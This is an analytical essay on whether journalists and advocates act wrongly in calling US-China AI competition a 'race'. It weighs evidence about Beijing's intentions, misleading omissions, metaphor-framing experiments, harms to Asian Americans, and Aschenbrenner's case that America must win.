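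On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for a US-China dialogue on AI. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying both sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further the following week in Shenzhen. Bessent also warned the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

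By mid-November the governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents. These terms would not slow either country down, and they are compatible with a race. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. But the dialogue counts against the belief, which often accompanies the race claim, that China would never cooperate on the dangers of AI.

The name of the dialogue could mislead people too. Trump had begun to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the American government used that name for the talks. VOA explained that the term meant what people usually call AI. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name, while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Two days later the ministry's spokesman called the talks "the artificial intelligence intergovernmental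 dialogue", as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. Someone who read only that the two presidents had discussed super intelligence could easily conclude that both governments were trying to build AI far beyond human ability.

### Evidence for one claim, cited for another

People who argue that there is a race often support the claim about the Chinese government with evidence for one of the other three claims. David Sacks did something like this in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Transformer quotes him as saying that R1 "shows that the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. R1 showed that a Chinese company could build a very good model, but not what the Chinese government was trying to build.

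Much of the evidence that reporters use has the same limitation:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars to reach AGI | American companies are racing each other | Whether anyone in China is racing them |
| The White House says that America must win | The American government wants to lead in AI | Whether China wants the same prize |
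| Alibaba's chief executive calls AGI the company's primary objective | A Chinese company is pursuing AGI | Whether the government shares that objective |
| Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones | Chinese companies want to catch up cheaply | Whether they could or would take the lead |
| Beijing announces 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics | The Chinese government wants strong industries | Whether it wants superintelligence, or wants it first |

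The Communist Party has far more power over Alibaba than Washington has over OpenAI, and it could take over Alibaba's project if the company came close to AGI. Someone could therefore object that the line between Chinese companies and their government is too sharp. The possibility of a takeover is a fair reason to worry about what Chinese companies are doing, but Reed's headline is about what the government is doing now, not what it could do later.

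The confusion is easier because "AI race" can refer to several competitions. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that competition with China is real and carries real risks, but questions important parts of the story about AGI. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that who is ahead might depend on how one defines the competition. Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that some people want their country to win because they expect superintelligence, while others see AI as an ordinary technology that is important to lead in, and that both groups may support the same policies. So if twenty officials tell a reporter there is a "race", they may not all mean a race to AGI.

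Reed should also ask how her witnesses know what they claim. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. An executive who wants a government contract may still be right about China. But if six executives repeat what they heard at the same conference, Reed should count them as one source.

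Reed's accuracy defence therefore depends on what she found during her months of research. If she had Chinese government documents setting out a plan to reach AGI before the United States, her evidence would be better than anything now public, and the critics would have to answer it. If she had only the kinds of evidence in the table, she could have reported that American companies are racing, that Washington wants to lead, that some Chinese companies want AGI and that Beijing's intentions are unclear. Her readers were entitled to know all of this, but it doesn't support her headline.

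### When the prophecy comes true

Suppose that by 2030 nobody doubts that both governments are racing to superintelligence. Reed will probably feel that she was right all along.

In 2026 she wrote that the Chinese government was racing. If China began in 2028, her claim was false when she made it, even if the same words would be true later. A writer who instead predicted in 2026 that there would be a race by 2030 would have been right, but he may have had no good reason for the prediction. Similarly, if China started an "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2027, that would not give Sam Altman the evidence he lacked when he reportedly said in 2017 that China had already started one.

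We judge other professionals the same way. A doctor who diagnoses a disease without examining the patient has done his job badly, even if a later test finds the disease. He has done even worse if the drug he prescribed caused the disease.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this last possibility makes. Suppose that the evidence available in 2026 gives a 20% chance that China is already racing. If it is, there is a 90% chance that everyone will see a race by 2030. If it isn't, and talk of a race has no influence, let the chance be 10%. Then the probability that China was racing in 2026, given that everyone sees a race in 2030, is

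(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%.

So if talk has no influence, a race in 2030 is quite good evidence that Reed was right. Now suppose that American talk of a race is likely to provoke China, so that there is a 60% chance of a visible race in 2030 even if China isn't racing in 2026. The probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27%.

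The same event now raises the probability only from 20% to 27%. The more likely it is that talk of a race can start one, the weaker a later race is as evidence that the talk was accurate. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a writer who believes her articles influence governments should be less reassured when they come true.

The critics also deserve to be judged by the evidence they had at the time. If China starts racing in 2028, people will quote *The Most Dangerous Fiction* to mock it. That will be unfair if Ó hÉigeartaigh described the evidence of 2025 correctly, especially since he warned that the fiction might become true.

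### True sentences, misleading article

A writer can also mislead people without writing a false sentence. Imagine an article with this paragraph: "Alibaba's chief executive says that AGI is his company's primary objective. China's new five-year plan mentions general AI. Beijing has announced 1 trillion yuan for AI and robotics. President Xi has told officials to master advanced chips." Most readers would conclude that the Chinese government has an expensive programme to build AGI. The writer never says that, and could defend each sentence to a fact-checker.

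She could correct the impression in about two lines by adding that the five-year plan refers to exploring paths to general AI, that the money also covers robots, and that the main national plan for AI doesn't mention AGI. If she knew these facts and left them out because they spoiled the story, she misled her readers about as effectively as if she had lied.

No article can include everything, so a reasonable test of an omission is whether the missing fact would change what a sensible reader concludes about the main question. Reed could leave out the history of the Chinese semiconductor industry, but if she had found that most Chinese policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, she would have needed to report it.

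Critics of race talk can fail this test too. The Wire China article credits DeepSeek and Alibaba with some of the best open models in the world, but doesn't mention that the heads of both companies have said they want AGI. Readers could easily think that only Americans want it. The omission doesn't undermine what the article says about the Chinese government, but an article correcting a misleading picture of China should have included these statements. Transformer does report these ambitions.

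Omission matters for the accuracy defence because readers are entitled to an account they can use, and true sentences chosen to produce a false belief don't give them one. Reed therefore has to defend the impression her article leaves as well as the sentences in it.

### Suicide reports

According to the last premise, telling people what they are entitled to know is not wrong, even if others act badly on it. Journalists already accept some limits on telling people such things. When someone famous dies by suicide, the death is news, and a report of it can be true in every detail. Organizations such as the World Health Organization nevertheless publish guidelines asking reporters not to describe the method, make the story more prominent than necessary, or give a single simple cause. They also ask reporters to tell readers where to find help.

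These guidelines exist because suicides can rise after such reports. The sociologist David Phillips found this in 1974 by comparing American suicide figures before and after front-page stories. In a 2020 paper in the medical journal *BMJ*, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the results of many later studies. Suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide, and when reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. They found no clear link between general reporting about suicide and the number of deaths.

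There is also some evidence that following guidelines helps. Newspapers in Vienna agreed in 1987 to change how they covered suicides on the city's underground, and suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year. This was one city, with fairly small numbers and no comparison group. An unusually bad period might have ended anyway, though the numbers stayed low for years afterwards. An Austrian study in 2010 found that suicides fell after reports about people who had got through a suicidal crisis.

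A defender of the premise could reply that readers were entitled to know that the celebrity had died, but not how. That seems right, and it would save the premise by narrowing the entitlement. Either way, a reporter who included the method couldn't defend herself just by saying that her report was true. She published a detail that readers didn't need, and she could have known that it might lead to more deaths.

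Reed likewise can't dismiss the effects of her article just because it is accurate. But she has much less evidence about those effects than someone reporting a suicide has. Researchers have compared thousands of deaths across many reports and countries, so an editor who ignores the suicide guidelines is ignoring a known risk. There is only one rivalry between the United States and China, and nobody has measured the effect of describing it, so Reed has to guess.

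The other difference is that a reporter can remove the method from a story about a suicide and still report the death. In Reed's article, the part that might frighten officials is the news itself, that a rival government is racing, and without it she would have no story. The guidelines therefore aren't a reason for her to keep quiet, but they do suggest something she might add. Just as a report on a suicide can give a helpline number, her article can mention that the two governments have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents. This is true and relevant, and it shows readers that racing is not the only option anyone has tried.

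### Northern Rock

A better comparison for Reed is a case in which the news itself did the damage. On the evening of 13 September 2007, the BBC's business editor, Robert Peston, correctly reported that Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The next morning customers queued outside Northern Rock's branches, and they withdrew about £1 billion that day, although the regulator had said the bank was solvent. The queues ended only after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee the bank's deposits.

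The customers were acting reasonably. Deposit insurance at the time covered all of the first £2,000 and 90% of the next £33,000, so someone with £50,000 in the bank could have lost up to £18,300. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, later said that it was rational to join a run once it had started.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's report, *The Run on the Rock*, published in January 2008, put most of the blame on the bank's directors, who had relied on short-term borrowing in the financial markets. That borrowing had dried up in August, weeks before the broadcast. The report also criticised the regulator for supervising the bank badly. In 2009 the committee questioned Peston and other journalists about the press's role in the wider banking crisis.

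The best complaint against the BBC is that an orderly announcement might have prevented the queues. But the authorities were already preparing to announce the support, so Peston brought the news forward by a few days at most, and they had no full guarantee ready to go with it. Depositors also had a strong claim to know their bank was in trouble, since it held their money. If the BBC had kept quiet, investors in the City who had heard the rumours could have protected themselves while ordinary savers could not.

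So the last premise seems to hold here. The report was true and important, people had a right to it, and it did harm mainly because other people had run a bank badly. If Reed had discovered a real Chinese programme to reach superintelligence first, she could fairly compare herself to Peston. Publishing might have worsened the rivalry, but the public would have needed to know, and the people who started the programme would have borne most of the blame.

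The comparison is much less helpful if Reed had only the evidence that is now public. Peston reported an event, the bank's request for support, which either had happened or hadn't. Reed's headline is about what a government is trying to do. If Peston had learned of the request and reported that Northern Rock was bankrupt, he would have made the same kind of leap as a reporter who learns of Alibaba's ambitions and writes that Beijing is racing to AGI. The queues might have been the same, but he couldn't have defended himself by saying he had told the truth.

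The damage from a mistake about China would also be harder to undo. The British government could end a bank run in a day by promising to pay the depositors, but no authority above the United States and China can promise each of them that it will be safe if it holds back. Reporters therefore have reason to demand better evidence before writing that a government is racing than they would for a story about a bank.

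## Tone and the choice of the word "race"

Suppose Reed cuts her article to the claims that the public evidence supports, and recommends nothing. Her editor offers her two headlines, "US and China Compete on Advanced AI" and "Inside the AI Race America Could Lose". The second would probably frighten more people, though the article is the same. Would Reed do anything wrong by choosing that headline?

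### What the word "race" implies

A footrace has one track, a finish line, a few runners and one winner, and a runner who slows down usually loses. AI development only partly matches this picture.

Unlike in a race on a single track, who is ahead in AI depends on what people measure. In November 2026 a columnist in Global Times collected figures that favoured different countries. The best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on one leaderboard in March, and by September Chinese models were processing more text than American ones on OpenRouter, a platform offering many models. But the United States kept an advantage in computing power and in some of the most advanced models. The columnist concluded that AI is no longer "a linear relay race" and that innovation now comes from several centres. A state newspaper has reasons to print that conclusion, but the figures do make it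 hard to name one leader.

AGI, the supposed finish line, has so many definitions that honest judges could disagree about whether anyone had reached it. And unlike a runner, who stops at the finish, a company that built AGI would have strong reason to use it to build something better.

People usually describe the AI race as a contest between the United States and China, although the companies developing AI also compete with others in their own country. This description treats everyone else as spectators. The AI Now Institute similarly objects that talk of a "values war" between the two countries implies that the rest of the world has no values of its own.

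The idea of a single winner is useful to some of the people who spread it. As Mint points out, a company that needs capital benefits if investors believe that the first to reach AGI will have "something akin to an eternal global monopoly". Those investors may be right, but their belief needs an argument, and the word "race" makes that easy to forget. The word also leaves out the possibility that everybody loses, including people who aren't competing.

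Finally, a racer who slows down usually loses, which makes the word "race" useful to opponents of a moratorium. But racing drivers sometimes slow down together. After a serious crash in Formula One, a safety car comes out and the drivers follow it without overtaking. The leader keeps first place but loses most of his lead because the other cars catch up. American officials who oppose a pause could fairly say that they fear losing most of their country's lead in the same way.

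Another metaphor can make slowing down look harmless. The Global Times columnist was replying to a Western outlet that had compared the United States to a speedboat and China to a water-skier behind it. A skier can't overtake the boat and sinks if it stops, so America could apparently pause without losing anything. The columnist mocked this by asking why American companies don't all lie down and sleep. The metaphor is also unfair to Chinese engineers, since it implies that they can only follow. But the race metaphor also prejudges whether to pause, so anyone who rejects the water-skier metaphor for that reason should be equally suspicious of it.

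### "Arms race", "competition" and "rivalry"

"Arms race" adds connotations of weapons and fear to the word "race". In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the framing wrong and counterproductive after Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, said in a debate that America might be losing the AI arms race to China.

They thought the race framing was wrong because machine learning is a collection of tools for purposes as different as recognising objects and composing symphonies, so it is unclear what "winning" would mean. They also denied that AI was a strategic weapon and expected it only to bring gradual improvements to existing military systems such as drones. They thought the framing was counterproductive because countries that believe they are in an arms race are less willing to share data and software, even to prevent pandemics or respond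 to disasters.

Pascal and Hwang wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military AI and called American leadership "imperative", but they insisted that leading is different from winning. In their view, a leader also has to shape the rules and keep the competition from ending in a catastrophic conflict.

The first argument is weaker against today's race claim than it was against Yang. People who speak of a race to AGI mean one kind of system rather than a set of tools, and many of them think it would be the most important strategic weapon ever built. The argument about sharing doesn't depend on what AI turns out to be.

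"Arms race" also has an advantage over plain "race", because most people know that an arms race can end badly for both sides and that governments have reduced some of the danger through negotiation. Pascal and Hwang themselves compared talks about AI in nuclear command systems to Cold War arms control. A writer who wants to warn both governments may therefore have good reason to use the more frightening term.

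"Competition" allows for many participants, several prizes and some cooperation. Phone makers, for example, compete fiercely but still agree on the shape of a charging socket. The word can be too mild, though: if a government secretly planned to build superintelligence first and dominate everyone else, calling this "competition" would mislead readers. "Rivalry" implies that two parties measure themselves against each other, usually with some distrust, but not that the contest will end. It probably fits the public evidence about the two governments best, while "race" fits the American companies better.

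### Experiments on metaphors

The best-known experiments on how much one word matters are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the answers from the "beast" group favoured enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, compared with 56% from the "virus" group. The rest favoured social reform. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, and most cited the statistics.

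In a second experiment the two reports differed by a single word, and the gap was about as large. In a third, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either metaphor, and the gap disappeared. The position of the metaphor also seemed to matter. It affected which aspect of the problem people wanted to investigate when it opened the report, but had no clear effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think that people use an early metaphor to organise everything they read afterwards. If so, "race" would influence readers more in Reed's headline than in her last paragraph.

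The same researchers found a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*). But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They added a group that read "Crime is a problem", without a metaphor, which the original studies had lacked. Their largest experiment had 1,026 people, enough for a good chance of detecting a small effect.

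Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of one answer had changed. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that answer and pooled the largest of the four experiments with new data of their own, 34.0% of the "beast" group and 29.6% of the "virus" group chose enforcement. Under the old classification, the pooled data showed an effect in the opposite direction. The reclassification is reasonable, but a result that changes direction with the coding of one answer isn't very solid.

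They then ran a simpler experiment, in which people could choose only between more police patrols and better education. The table shows its results beside the earlier ones. The last column gives the effect size *w*, for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium.

| Experiment | People compared | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, several phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% | 0.18 |
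| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2011, one word | 246 | 71% | 54% | 0.16 |
| Steen and colleagues 2014, largest experiment | 697 | 53% | 55% | 0.02, in the wrong direction |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky 2015, two options | 521 | 61% | 53% | 0.09 |

The percentages for Steen and colleagues are based on each person's first choice under the old classification. The first three effect sizes are calculated from the published counts.

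In their 2015 experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky tested whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor, and reported a *p*-value of 0.039. If people were equally likely to choose either kind of answer, a result at least that far from half would turn up about 4% of the time. Comparing the two metaphor groups directly gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The 2011 paper had claimed that metaphors could divide people more than party membership does, but in the 2015 experiment Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 percentage points and the metaphor groups by less than 8.

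A German study gave an equally uncertain result. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, analysed 115 people's answers and found the expected effect, with a one-tailed *p*-value of 0.034. This analysis left out answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally, about a quarter of the total. When they included these answers, as the original study had done, the effect was no longer significant.

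The broader research gives a little more support. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 results from experiments on political metaphors, with 34,783 participants. On average, the metaphors influenced beliefs and attitudes, and the effect was larger when a metaphor shaped the whole message than when it appeared only in the wording. Election coverage, for instance, can treat politics as a sport just by concentrating on who is ahead in the polls. Deleting "race" from Reed's article might therefore change very little if every paragraph still reported who had gained on whom.

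### From crime and climate to AI

The psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Paul Thibodeau and Teenie Matlock tested the word "race" in an experiment described in The Conversation. They asked 3,000 Americans to read short articles about climate change that differed only in whether they called it a "war against" climate change, a "race against" it, or an "issue". Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version and were more willing to save energy and otherwise change their behaviour. Responses to the "issue" version tended to fall in between, so "race" seems to have alarmed readers less than no metaphor at all.

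This doesn't show that "race" is harmless in Reed's headline. More urgency could make people more willing to cooperate in a race against climate change, where everybody is on the same team, but less willing in a race against China. The climate experiment suggests that critics should object more to what "race" implies about the other side than to any general power of the word to frighten people. It also gives them more reason to worry about "war".

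Frightening people doesn't reliably change their opinions. Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) found in *The climate battle in America* that war metaphors alarmed Republicans but that Democrats were more likely to act. According to Lancaster University's summary of the study, the metaphors also made both groups more anxious. Flusberg concludes in *War metaphors in public discourse* that such metaphors reliably sound urgent and negative, but their effects depend on context, so blanket verdicts on them are misguided.

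None of these experiments compared "race" with "competition" in an article about AI. The crime studies suggest that a single word might change the answers of a few readers in a hundred, or of none. They may underestimate the effect of metaphors in real debates, where people encounter the same metaphor for years. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, also found that the metaphors scholars analyse in real political texts are typically more negative and extreme than those researchers test in experiments.

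In the two experiments where Steen and colleagues asked people for their views both before and after reading, the report on crime made them favour enforcement more, whichever metaphor it used, if any. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. Some of this rise may have been sensible, because the first question was about large cities in general and the second was about a city where crime was rising fast. But if articles about AI work in the same way, most of the effect will come from what Reed reports, and a milder headline will remove little of it.

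### A harm that needs no race

So far the worry about tone has been that alarming words might help start or speed up a race. Kerry McInerney, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2024 that the story of an AI arms race also does harm more directly. In her view, it presents the United States and China as opposed civilisations and has harmed Asian Americans.

In a related essay for the AI Now Institute, McInerney accepts that concern about the Chinese government's use of AI for surveillance and repression is urgent and necessary. But she thinks the report of the commission led by Schmidt and Work strengthens the belief that a conflict of civilisations is inevitable and just. She traces the emotional force of this belief to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western view of Asian people and countries as inherently threatening.

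If newspapers describe the rival as a civilisation rather than a government, their readers may begin to suspect people of Chinese descent, because people may treat ancestry as membership of a civilisation, though it doesn't make anyone part of a government. An engineer in California whose family left China two generations ago could then lose a job or a research grant, even if neither government spends another dollar on AI.

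Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, criticises people who treat AI as a battle for the future of human progress that "the Chinese must lose". She also quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". An article from the University of Michigan on reactions to DeepSeek describes "techno-Orientalism", a habit of associating East Asia with technology that is exotic and less than human.

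Official suspicion of China has harmed individuals. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, with hiding ties to China, and they dropped the case a year later. When the department ended the programme in February 2022, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said that grouping cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently.

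Arms-race talk about AI may have added to hostility toward Asian Americans, but nobody has measured by how much. The China Initiative had other causes, and so did the hostility that Asian Americans met during the pandemic, when the White House talked about "the China virus". The New Republic points out that "Yellow Peril–style propaganda" had served American policy long before Trump took office.

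Reed can act on McInerney's argument without a measurement, because the precaution has almost no downside. She can write "the Chinese government" or "Alibaba" instead of "the Chinese", which is never less informative and usually more so. That would be a good reason to change the wording even if she were certain her article would have no effect in Beijing.

### The same facts in three registers

Tone is easier to judge when the facts stay the same. These three invented passages use the figures from Global Times and add that American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. None recommends anything.

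A neutral description might read, "The best American AI model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on one leaderboard in March. By September, Chinese models were processing more text than American ones on the platform OpenRouter. American companies still make some of the most advanced models. They also still have more advanced computing power, partly because export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy."

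An urgent version reads, "America's lead in AI has narrowed to just 2.7%. Chinese models have already overtaken American ones on the platform OpenRouter. Export controls on chips still give American companies an advantage in computing power, but nobody knows how long it will last."

A martial description might read, "China is closing in. America's AI lead is down to a razor-thin 2.7%, and Beijing's models have already captured OpenRouter. Export controls on chips are now the last line of defence in the battle for the future."

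We can see what a phrase adds by restating it in the plainest possible words and asking what evidence would disprove it.

| Phrase | In plain words | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| "has narrowed" | The lead used to be bigger | Information, which the neutral passage left out |
| "lead in AI" | The leaderboard measures AI as a whole | A broader claim, which the figures don't support |
| "just", "razor-thin" | The lead is small | Mostly pressure, since readers aren't told what a large lead would be |
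| "nobody knows how long it will last" | The future of the lead is uncertain | Information, though it is true of almost any lead |
| "Beijing's models" | The Chinese government owns or controls the models | A new claim without evidence |
| "captured" | Chinese models process more text there | Pressure, since users can switch back tomorrow |
| "last line of defence" | America has no other advantage, and China is attacking | A false claim and an unsupported one |
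| "battle for the future" | Very little | Pressure |

Unlike the other two passages, the neutral one doesn't mention that the gap has been shrinking, which a reader needs to know to understand the situation. The worst phrases in the martial passage also make factual claims. "Last line of defence" falsely implies that American companies no longer make any of the most advanced models. If a critic complains only that the passage is alarmist, its author can reply that people have different tastes in prose. It would be better to ask him what evidence he has that the models are Beijing's.

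The loaded wording that remains after we take out the false and unsupported claims is "just", "razor-thin", "captured" and "battle for the future". These terms make readers feel that somebody must do something, and in the right context could imply what, but they don't help readers decide whether anything needs to be done. This is a fault, though a smaller one than inventing facts about China.

### When alarm is accurate

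A calm tone can mislead people too. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch, and engineers prepared slides for NASA's managers about the possible damage. They titled one slide with the reassuring claim that test data showed "conservatism". A line at the bottom gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. The shuttle broke apart on its way home and all seven astronauts died. A blunter slide might not have saved them, but a busy manager could easily have read this one and missed the danger.

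Reporters should match their tone to the evidence, and some evidence warrants alarm. If Reed had strong evidence that a government was about to hand control of its weapons to an unreliable AI system, a flat article would leave her readers less well informed than an alarming one.

This standard is harder to apply when a disaster is unlikely but would be terrible. Alarming words on their own usually convey how bad something would be but not how likely it is. A good doctor who thinks a patient has a one-in-twenty chance of cancer explains both, without sounding alarmed or playing down the risk. A writer can do the same by saying that a race could end in catastrophe and then stating how sure anyone is that two governments are racing.

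Different parts of an article may also call for different tones. Reed has good evidence that American companies are in a hurry and that many researchers think the hurry is dangerous, so she can write about both with some urgency. Her evidence about Beijing's intentions is much weaker. If she uses the same alarmed tone throughout, readers will probably worry as much about the Chinese government's plans as about the dangers she has documented. The title "Inside the AI Race America Could Lose" is most alarming about the part of the story she knows least about. She could use "AI Companies Are Racing. Is Beijing?" instead.

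## Saying that America must win

Pryor ends his article with "America must win", which is a recommendation, so the article would not be a report even with a calmer headline and tone.

Pryor adopts winning as a goal when he writes that sentence. Reed can leave her readers to decide why it matters who wins. Because Pryor has already decided, he owes his readers his reasons, which must address the downsides of winning as well as the benefits.

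He also gives his readers a new reason to act, whereas Reed leaves them to work out for themselves what to do. A senator who respects his judgment may think, "This man spent months on the subject, and he believes we should race." Patients who can't follow the medical research often take a drug for the same kind of reason, because their doctor recommends it.

Finally, Pryor can no longer say that he merely foresaw a larger American programme. Philosophers distinguish what a person intends from what she only foresees. A dentist foresees that drilling will hurt but doesn't intend the pain, since a painless treatment would suit her just as well. Suppose Congress ignores both articles. Pryor has then failed to get the larger programme he asked for, but Reed has still succeeded if she only wanted to inform people.

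Like Reed, Pryor only foresees the larger budget in Beijing and doesn't intend it, since he would be delighted if China did nothing. The two journalists' intentions therefore differ much more clearly over what America does than over how China reacts, and critics of race talk complain mostly about China's reaction. But Pryor is asking for what would provoke that reaction, so he has to show that winning is worth provoking it.

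### How Aschenbrenner gets to "must"

Pryor's sentence is too short to show how a writer moves from evidence to advice. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the same recommendation at length in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, mainly in the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". The chapter contains forecasts about superintelligence, claims about China and recommendations to the US government.

Aschenbrenner forecasts that billions of automated scientists and engineers could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead, by his estimate, and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. It might even overcome nuclear deterrence, because AI could help find submarines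 and shoot down missiles. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough.

The Gulf War is evidence that an army with much better technology wins, but not that AI would produce such a gap in a year or two. Some experts also doubt the forecast about nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

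The claims about China are more cautious than the essay's reputation suggests. Aschenbrenner wrote that the best Chinese models matched only the second tier of American laboratories, and that Chinese developers often copied American designs. His argument was that China could catch up:

- China could already make chips good enough for the purpose, although they gave perhaps two or three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's.
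- In a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.
- American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the methods it lacked, or even a finished AGI.

All of this concerns what China could do, rather than what it was doing. He wrote "If and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", which implies that in June 2024 the Chinese Communist Party had not yet done so. "Wakes up" is also a loaded phrase, because people can wake up only to something real. It would describe a government that studied the same evidence and disagreed with him as still unaware.

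He then moves from forecasting to giving advice. After saying that he wouldn't count on Chinese incompetence, he writes that "we need to operate under the assumption" of a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". This is a policy, like treating every gun as loaded. It may be wise even if most guns are empty, but following it gives us no evidence that a particular gun is loaded. He then admits, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and lists its crimes, including the detention of a million Uyghurs. These are strong reasons to fear a Chinese victory but very little evidence that Beijing was trying to build superintelligence first. Yet later in the chapter he writes that "The free world must prevail over the authoritarian powers in this race", treating a race that China might join as one already under way.

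Near the start of the chapter, he does the same thing in a single sentence: "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win." He joins a description and a recommendation with "and" as though he had established both in the same way. Someone could accept the description and conclude instead that the United States must negotiate.

Aschenbrenner has a serious argument against negotiating. He expects any agreement to collapse because, if a lead of a few months is decisive, each side can gain enormously by cheating. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by secretly building a few more. But his argument is also a forecast about what American officials will do, and he addresses it to them. If they believe him and never try to negotiate, there will be no treaty,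 whether or not his argument was sound.

His recommendations are less warlike than "must win" suggests. He wants the government to lock down the laboratories and keep large computing clusters out of dictatorships, and he wants the companies to work with the military. Once an American victory is certain, he would offer China a deal that includes a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. None of this requires AI companies to go as fast as they can. He wants a lead partly so that the United States can slow down without falling behind. Promoting a lead therefore isn't the same as promoting haste, though a reader who remembers only the slogan will probably take it as a call for haste.

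*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his narrative is "performative" and not descriptive, because it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. But a forecast can help cause what it predicts and still be a forecast. Aschenbrenner doesn't need that defence anyway, because he isn't claiming only to be describing the race, at least when he writes that the United States must win. The essay's better objection is that he turns a danger to humanity into a problem of national defence. This is only partly fair, because he spends much of the chapter on the danger that humanity will destroy itself.

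### A commission, an advertisement and a plan

Three shorter American texts have the same message, but their authors were in very different positions.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) wrote in *The Manhattan Trap* that this view had not yet much influenced American military and industrial policy, which still aimed mainly at a general technological advantage over China. If they were right, the government wasn't yet racing to AGI, and the commission was asking it to start. The commission is partly responsible for the decision, because Congress created it to give advice.

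On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang told the new president in a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that "America must win the AI war." Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies and worked for the Pentagon. Pryor's conclusion is worded almost identically, but his readers can at least compare it with the evidence in his article, whereas Wang's slogan gives them nothing to check. Wang's business interest made an argument more necessary, though it doesn't show that he was wrong.

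The slogan also left open what winning would require. Two months later Wang, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt published a strategy paper that warned against a Manhattan Project for AGI, because rivals might sabotage one or retaliate. Wang and the commission both wanted America to win, but he co-wrote an argument against the commission's main proposal.

The White House published "Winning the Race" in July 2025 and, unlike the commission and Wang, could carry out its own advice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing to AGI if its main aim in AI policy is to get there before others by speeding up its own development. On this definition, declaring a race helps start one, because officials who would rather go slowly then have to argue against declared policy. The White House can also change its budget to make its claim of a race true, whereas Reed would have to correct her article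 if there turned out to be no race.

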